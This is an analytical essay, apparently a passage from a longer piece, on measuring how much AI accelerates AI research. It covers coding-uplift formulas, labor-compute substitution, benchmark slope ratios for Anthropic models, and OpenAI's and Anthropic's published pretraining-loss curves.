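People may also write code that does something new but hardly matters, like the Cadillac tasks described earlier. The production function accounts for some of this, because eight times as much code yields only 2.83 times as much research. Kwa would apply a further discount only if there were reason to expect more barely useful code than the formula predicts. If half of the new lines contributed nothing, the real increase in code would be fourfold and the uplift would be 2.

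Rush's objection combines this problem with verbosity. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7 times. The basic formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. The table shows how the uplift depends on these guesses and on the share of time that coding took before AI.

| Coding share before AI | All 8 times counts | 4.4 times, after a verbosity factor of 1.83 | 2.7 times, from Rush's guesses |
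|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Rush is also more worried than Kwa about whose code the figure covers. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If much of the increase came from people who build products for customers, the extra code could help the company without speeding up research. Kwa agrees that research acceleration would be lower in that case, but treats Anthropic as mainly a research company.

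### When people code because they enjoy it

The model uses how people divide their time as evidence of what is valuable. That inference fails if they spend more time coding because it has become fun or because the company encourages it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Anthropic's researchers now spend 70% of their time coding, up from 50%, and code 5.7 times as fast. They produce 5.7 × 0.7 / 0.5, or 8 times as much code as before. If they made the change because the extra code was worth the time, the elasticity is 1.5 and the uplift is 2.86. But if the true elasticity is 1, the best split is still half and half, and they are neglecting their other work, which has fallen to 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of its former level. The uplift is then √(8 × 0.6), or 2.19, though the company's records would look the same in both cases.

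Kwa finds the assumption that people choose sensibly somewhat dubious, and expects the error to grow as AI becomes more useful. One reason for doubt is that the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience, which would not apply at Anthropic, but the trial offered little support for that explanation.

### Gains outside coding

The estimate assumes that AI doesn't speed up a researcher's other work, which probably makes it too low. If AI makes that work 1.3 times faster, the uplift rises from 2.83 to √(8 × 1.3), or 3.22. With the verbosity factor of 1.83 included, it rises from 2.1 to 2.4. Help with reading papers or interpreting results could therefore offset a good part of the reduction for verbosity. But AI could also slow other work down, for instance if researchers spend more time in meetings to keep track of what everyone's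 agents are doing.

Coding alone would hardly explain Cotra's estimate from November 2026, a labor uplift of perhaps 10. With a coding share of one half and an elasticity of 1, an uplift of 10 would require 100 times as much code as before AI. Either AI had by then sped up a lot of work besides coding, or one of the two methods is wrong. Neither figure is the speed-up of the company's research as a whole, which also depends on compute.

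### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could settle much of this from its own records. The most useful number would be the share of time its researchers spent coding before agents arrived, since plausible values give uplifts from less than 2 to about 3.5. Comparing that share with today's would also indicate the elasticity, which would be close to 1 if the two shares were similar. METR's survey already asks technical workers how they divide their time among activities. A company could ask its staff the same question, though they would have to remember how they worked before AI.

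Anthropic could measure verbosity by having a model shorten samples of old and new code as far as possible without changing what the code does. If the new code shrank by half and the old code by a fifth, the verbosity factor would be 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. Counting tests and documentation separately would show how much of the increase is in the program itself. Epoch AI's estimates of the hours behind each change would reduce the problem of verbosity, but not the problem of code that is barely useful.

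Finding such code is harder. Anthropic could sort merged code into research and product work, then check how much of the research code anyone reran or used in an experiment that informed a later decision. A script that ran only once may still have settled an important question, so researchers would need to judge a sample of the code themselves, preferably without knowing which changes an agent wrote.

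## From faster researchers and many agents to faster progress

If AI did half the work of a research project instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. In the earlier formula for partly accelerated work, 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), however large the speed-up *s* on a share *p* of the work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science with an example where AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster. The whole speeds up by about 65%, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 67%.

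The ceiling is higher if researchers can use more of the work that AI now does instantly. With the production function that Kwa applied to code and an elasticity of 0.5, if half the work becomes instant, researchers can put all their time into the other half and get twice as much of it done. That alone would make research twice as fast, but having unlimited amounts of the instant work makes it four times as fast. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1 for the tasks that make up AI research, so some ceiling remains until AI can do all of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, the gain likewise depends on the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs, and how productive it is at them.

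AI doesn't shorten some of the time researchers spend waiting. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training run can take three months or more. Developers can avoid part of the wait by improving a model they have already trained, but nobody has measured how much time this saves.

### Why ten researchers are worth less than one who is ten times faster

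Growth economists usually describe research with an equation like this:

rate of progress = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

*L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI algorithms. If β is positive, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is normally below 1, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress.

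Working faster avoids this penalty because each step in a chain of experiments and discussions takes less time. If everyone works *s* times as fast, effective labor is *s* × *L*^λ. With λ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers provide √10, or about 3.2, times the effective labor, while the same researchers working ten times faster provide ten times as much. Adding researchers is called parallel labor acceleration, and speeding them up is called serial labor acceleration. Running more agents mostly provides the parallel kind.

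Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives several reasons why adding researchers in parallel speeds up research less than proportionally. Two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced no more than one team would have. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Large groups also have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Copies of one model may be worse at this than an equal number of people, because they share biases and tend to overlook the same things.

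When people have to check and correct the agents' results, as they often do at OpenAI, their time is another limit. The number of agents can then grow much faster than the amount of supervised work.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that new insights can only come one after another, and that adding agents does not speed them up at all. Faster agents would still speed them up, because a model that thought 100 times faster than a person could do a year of that person's sequential thinking in a few days.

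Trammell expects automation to help with coordination too. New agents can start with the same knowledge as existing ones and share code and experiment logs without a training period. That could produce a large one-time gain. Developers may also eventually make agents more varied in their thinking than a human team. But at any given time, only so many agents can work together usefully, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

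### What 3.1 agent-workdays might be worth

For example, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If an agent-workday were equivalent to a human workday, total labor would be 4.1 times human labor alone. With λ at 0.5, effective labor would be √4.1, or about 2, times that of people alone.

But an agent-workday measures running time, not output, so it may be worth more or less than a human workday. The table shows the effective labor for different guesses about how many human workdays an agent-workday is worth.

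| Value of an agent-workday, in human workdays | Effective labor if λ = 0.5 | Effective labor if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Counting tokens instead of hours does not solve the problem. To estimate how many expert-level AI researchers a company could run, Chan, Winter and colleagues started from a benchmark on which models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, so their largest workforce estimate is 100 times the smallest. Taking the square root of each estimate still leaves a tenfold range.

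The value of λ is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses about 0.5 for coding. Chan, Winter and colleagues average historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill across three fields of AI research and get 1.4. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. More likely, compute grew alongside the number of researchers, so the estimate counts progress from added compute as progress from added researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues say this problem may make their measure of the returns to research too high.

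λ may not stay constant as the number of agents grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI workforce would take on the most easily divided tasks first, until additional agents had almost nothing useful to do but wait for experiments. Trammell proposes testing this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when additional agents begin to repeat one another's work. A company with thousands of agents could run this test more easily than almost anyone else.

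### Adding compute

Even faster researchers need chips to test their ideas. In Redwood Research's essay on Mythos Preview, Greenblatt proposes a simple formula for the combined effect:

research progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Both inputs are measured relative to a company without AI help. The exponents add up to 1, so if everyone worked four times faster and had four times the compute for experiments, research would go four times faster. If compute stays the same, a fourfold serial labor acceleration makes research about 2.15 times faster. The formula describes progress at one moment and doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find.

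Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster researchers don't speed up those gains. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast, overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

How much labor acceleration it takes to double progress therefore depends on what has to double:

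- For research progress alone to double, labor^0.55 must equal 2, which takes an acceleration of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.
- For overall AI progress to double, research must go 2.5 times faster, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That takes 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

Kwa uses the lower figure when discussing Anthropic's threshold, but the higher one fits better because the threshold concerns progress in overall capabilities. The required labor acceleration could be even higher. In the example in Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year and so contribute equally. To meet the threshold, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which takes a labor acceleration of 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4.

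Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. They change the results a great deal:

| Exponent on labor | Research speed-up from 4 times labor | Overall speed-up from 4 times labor | Labor acceleration that doubles research | Labor acceleration that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
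| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

These calculations hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of AI on labor, but real companies keep buying chips. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years while labor acceleration reached 3.5, the two together would multiply research progress by 8^0.45 × 2, or about 5.1. AI's help with labor would account for only the factor of 2. Some of the increase would just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but Kwa is not much reassured by a labor contribution below 2.

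Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose agents took a fifth of the chips that a company had been using for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula this would multiply research progress by 0.8^0.45, or about 0.9. A fourfold labor acceleration would then multiply progress by 1.94 instead of 2.15.

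### Why Anthropic expects a much smaller effect

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by making staff more productive would require a productivity uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the fourfold uplift in its survey, or about 40-fold.

If progress grows as a fixed power of uplift, that claim implies a very low exponent. Setting 40^ε equal to 2 gives

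ε = ln 2 / ln 40 = 0.19.

A fourfold uplift would then make overall progress only 1.3 times as fast (4^0.19). By contrast, Greenblatt's formula implies that an uplift of 40 would make research 7.6 times faster and overall progress 5.4 times faster.

Anthropic's main reason is the compute needed to test promising ideas at large scale. The company also expects returns to research effort to diminish over time. It has not published the calculation behind its estimate.

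Greenblatt is very skeptical that a true serial labor acceleration of 40 would only double progress. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply that doubling progress would take an acceleration of about 8, and asks Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it. Greenblatt also suggests that Anthropic's 40 may refer to a future survey result, in which case it would be weak evidence of serial labor acceleration.

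Modest differences in assumptions may explain some of the disagreement. If compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's example, and the exponent on labor is 0.3, the bottom of Greenblatt's range, then doubling overall progress takes a labor acceleration of 3^(1/0.3), or 39, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. The two sides may also be counting different kinds of labor. If an uplift of 40 meant having 40 times as many staff, and λ were 0.5, it would be equal to a serial acceleration of only √40, or 6.3, which is close to Greenblatt's 5.3.

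Spending offers a rough check on the exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company gets the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1%. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With an exponent of one third, doubling research would take a labor acceleration of 2³, or 8, and doubling overall progress would take 2.5³, or about 16. This is between the two sides' figures. But companies can only hire more people, not faster ones, so spending may understate the value of serial acceleration.

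### Can labor replace compute?

Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute, so making researchers faster always helps, even if the number of chips never changes. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits the gains. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting weights, the formula becomes 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/*s*), where *s* is the serial labor acceleration. This has the same form as Amdahl's law.

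| Serial labor acceleration | Research speed-up at an elasticity of 1 | Research speed-up at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The two assumptions give similar results at small accelerations, so it is hard to choose between them based on experience to date. At large accelerations, their results differ greatly. With an elasticity of 0.5, research can never go more than 2.2 times faster without more compute. By Greenblatt's accounting, faster labor alone could then never double the overall rate of progress.

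Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from companies' choices. They collected data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 observations of one company in one year. Over this period chips became much cheaper relative to staff. If compute can easily replace labor, companies should respond by using far more compute per employee. The elasticity σ is the slope in

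ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

The estimated σ was 2.58, so companies used about six times as much compute per employee when wages doubled relative to the price of compute. This suggests that labor and compute replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu's second model gives the opposite result. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models kept growing, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages even as each unit of compute got cheaper. With this model, they estimate σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

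The data are too weak to decide between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements. In the first model, one alternative way of calculating the price of compute lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

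The speedup depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run 1,000 of them with the compute it would use for one full-size test. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs in some areas, and faster labor could help them get better at it. However, some methods show their full value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. More efficient algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the second model, because they reduce the compute needed for small experiments and the largest training runs in the same proportion.

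AI researchers often expect compute to be a limiting factor. It came up as one in 11 of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), though some interviewees saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more of it.

The AI Futures Project also treats labor and compute as separate inputs to experiments. Its model assumes that coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about one third. It converts parallel coding uplift to serial uplift by taking the square root, so a parallel uplift of 1.8, roughly its median for the start of 2026, is a serial uplift of only 1.3. *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous models did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point. In a later description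 of the model, the gain from AI takes less time to double as AI automates more coding tasks, and AI can eventually do all of them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper version would use agents as the additional labor. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Based on the table, it would also help to ask about much larger changes, because a manager could hardly tell a gain of 1.4 from one of 1.5. The answers should be far apart at ten times the labor.

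### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

A progress multiplier describes how much AI helps now. Whether progress will keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research behind the next one. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this feedback would be strong enough for AI capabilities to accelerate even without growth in human labor or compute. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

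- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort, which they put at 1 because both grew about threefold a year
- the proportional increase in research effort for each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5

The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

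To estimate the actual increase in research productivity per point, they assumed that AI gave no uplift in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and a fourfold uplift by the time of Mythos Preview. They spread this uplift over 16 points, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives an increase of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below the threshold.

That figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to labor, not to all research effort. If Greenblatt's exponent is right, a fourfold labor uplift raises research effort only 2.15-fold, or about 5% per point. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Their test for a new model is whether it makes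 the company's research at least 15% more productive for each point it adds, a much smaller change than staff surveys have tried to measure.

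## Reading acceleration from the models an organization produces

If AI is speeding up a company's research, the company's models should improve faster than they used to. An analyst can therefore measure how fast successive models improve, then estimate how much of any change AI caused. This measurement reflects every kind of help from AI, including work by agents that no employee would mention in a survey. But it also reflects larger training runs and anything else that improves models, so it is harder to determine how much AI contributed than to detect a change in the rate of improvement.

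### How many benchmarks become one score

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links easy and hard benchmarks, so that old and new models can share one scale. It relies on item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who took different exams. In the version that Epoch AI used for an index of mathematics tests, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

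1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results at once. For the ECI, whole benchmarks take the place of questions. A model needs results on only some of the benchmarks, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of explanatory notes, points out.

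Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. Models at 170 and 180 would score 98.2% and 99.8%, so a few faulty questions could hide the difference between them.

Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, it finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

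Anthropic's internal version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them the company's own. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes. The two can still be close. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's scale, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports, and 147 on Epoch AI's. Internal benchmarks give Anthropic hard tests that outsiders lack, but outsiders can't check whether its training has come to favor those tests.

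### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

To look for acceleration, Anthropic picks a breakpoint and fits one straight line to its best models before that point and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier one's. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated it for Mythos Preview with two different breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
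|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the breakpoint by ten weeks hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. With the later breakpoint, the second line depends almost entirely on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. A one-point error in either score would change the slope over those 61 days by 6 points a year, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one by about 0.4. On the public scale, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Opus 4.6 extends about 1.6 points in each direction.

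The error in the score is probably largest for Mythos Preview, the model that produced the bend, because few benchmarks were still hard enough to measure it. The ratio of 1.86 is the more reliable of the two, but it also depends heavily on this model.

### What later models added

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. The company compared both models with a trend line through its earlier best models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or about four weeks ahead. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, which counts only models that set a new company high.

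Opus 4.7's return to the trend is weak evidence against acceleration, because nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to contribute much. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview since late February, but even that is a short time compared with how long it takes to develop a model. The result is better evidence that size explains part of Mythos Preview's lead. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests that it is a much larger model.

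The public scores from the following months allow a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 12.9 points a year. The rate since then depends on which model marks the end of the period:

| From Sonnet 4.5 to | ECI score | Points a year | Ratio to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 157.7 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
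| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 161.6 | 18.0 | 1.4 |

The ratio is highest when the period ends with Fable 5, which belongs to the same larger class as Mythos Preview. That ratio is also very uncertain, since Epoch AI's interval for Fable 5 alone, from 159.3 to 165.8, would put it anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1.

A lasting acceleration and a single jump look alike until more models appear. After METR published a chart of Anthropic's AECI scores, dprkay replotted them in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that they fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump, and that METR's slope ratio is 1.9. Scores have kept rising since. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*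 (2026) reports that Anthropic published results for three unreleased models in December 2026, and that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

Anthropic's own statements changed over the same months. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By early November, according to Cotra, the company had stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

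### Why Anthropic did not credit AI with the bend

Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that people had produced the gains in Mythos Preview. It interviewed the researchers behind the advances, and they said that AI had not helped significantly. This is the most direct evidence available, but Anthropic did not publish the details because they would help competitors. Researchers also know who had an idea better than they know how long testing it would have taken without AI. For example, if a person thought of a method that took 20 experiments to get right, and an agent wrote the code for all of them, AI may have brought the method forward by weeks.

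Anthropic also noted that Mythos Preview's own research contributions were smaller on inspection than staff had claimed. This is evidence against a sudden leap to autonomous research, but it doesn't rule out a speed-up from thousands of small time savings, because none of them would stand out as a contribution to investigate.

Another reason is that the slope ratio is backward-looking. A model's score depends on the research that went into building it, and the company did that research with earlier models. Suppose a new model helps a researcher find a better training method in March. The team tests the method until the end of May, and the next large training run takes from June to August. Further training and safety testing last until October. The first score that reflects the model's help then appears seven months after it gave that help, when the staff may already be using a newer model.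 (Methods that improve an existing model can show up sooner.)

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest how much earlier models could have helped. If the 50% gain from August 2025 were a serial labor acceleration of 1.5, then by Greenblatt's formula algorithmic research would be 1.25 times as fast and overall progress 1.17 times as fast. The doubling that staff reported for Opus 4.6 would make overall progress 1.3 times as fast. Both estimates of overall progress are well below 1.86, and staff estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, so Anthropic was probably right that AI had not caused most of the bend at Mythos Preview.

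The formula converts Mythos Preview's fourfold survey result into a 1.75-fold speed-up, which would appear mainly in models that Anthropic finished in the second half of 2026. This delay is also a reason not to rely on the slope ratio as a warning, because the company will have been working at the faster pace for months before the line bends.

### Other causes of a bend

Capabilities had already accelerated once, before agents were good enough to contribute much. In the April 2026 study that found acceleration on three of four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. This test guards against choosing a flexible curve that only fits the noise. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved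 two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Acceleration in an index may therefore reflect faster progress on tasks that are easy to check, more than on other tasks.

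Reinforcement learning might also explain Anthropic's more recent acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued into late 2026, points out that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled that year, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI-assisted research were the cause, it would be odd for each company to speed up only once, by a similar factor and at a different time. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

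One difficulty for this explanation is that Anthropic was already gaining from something other than pretraining. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, well before the bend. Anthropic may still have greatly expanded reinforcement learning afterwards. The two explanations also make different predictions, since the slope should rise once if the cause was a single change in training methods, but keep rising if AI helps more with each generation.

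More compute can also steepen the line. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心. This makes enormous training runs a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how fast compute grew, since even a ninefold increase, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 operations, would stay below that figure. METR, which saw the compute data, doubts that compute was the cause.

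Hiring can have a similar effect. If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, a company that doubles its research staff increases its effective labor 1.4-fold without any help from AI. A single important discovery can also lift one model far above the trend, after which progress returns to its earlier rate.

### Pretraining loss

All these models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token of a text. Developers can measure how well a model does this on text it has never seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

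loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss, also called log-perplexity, of ln 2, or about 0.69. Loss can keep falling after a benchmark's questions have become too easy to measure improvement, though it cannot reach zero because some text will always be unpredictable.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that training mostly produces a good predictor, which is equivalent to a good compressor of data, and that other techniques harness the intelligence this creates. Pachocki wants companies to use loss as a shared measure and proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about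 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At that level, the typical probability of the correct token is about one half, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, whose loss was about 0.904.

Two days later METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The data cover 13 models and a fixed set of code that OpenAI took from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines with a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

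Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so the line should flatten if compute grows steadily. It did not flatten, so something must have changed in how OpenAI trained its models or in how much compute it used.

The sevenfold ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was close to zero, so it does not mean that research became seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. If loss had fallen by 0.044 a year in that period instead of 0.022, the same recent decline would give a ratio of 3.5.

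gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used compute that it could not use well before. gw isn't certain of this but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the timing of the bend. It also predicts that the decline will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, which the next few models should show.

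Better training data could lower loss too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of typical datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Newer data multiplied compute efficiency by 12, and newer methods multiplied it by 3.7. They compared the models on benchmarks because loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different kinds of text. OpenAI's figures have a similar weakness, because putting more code into its training data would lower loss on its code even if the model became no better at anything else.

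Loss also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 0.9 per token, for a total of 90. Another predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 130 tokens, so its average is 90/130, or 0.69. The second model looks much better even though it isn't. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this effect. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that.

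### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which goes back to its first Claude model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on AECI:

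| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, the more capable model.

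An analyst who watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration. Tracking loss and the index together also helps identify the source of an acceleration. If the index starts rising faster while loss stays on trend, the gains probably came from training after pretraining. If loss also falls faster, pretraining has improved too, and the analyst can look for changes in data, methods and compute. Anthropic's November model had both a much lower loss and a much higher AECI score than the models before it. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss falls but not the levels.

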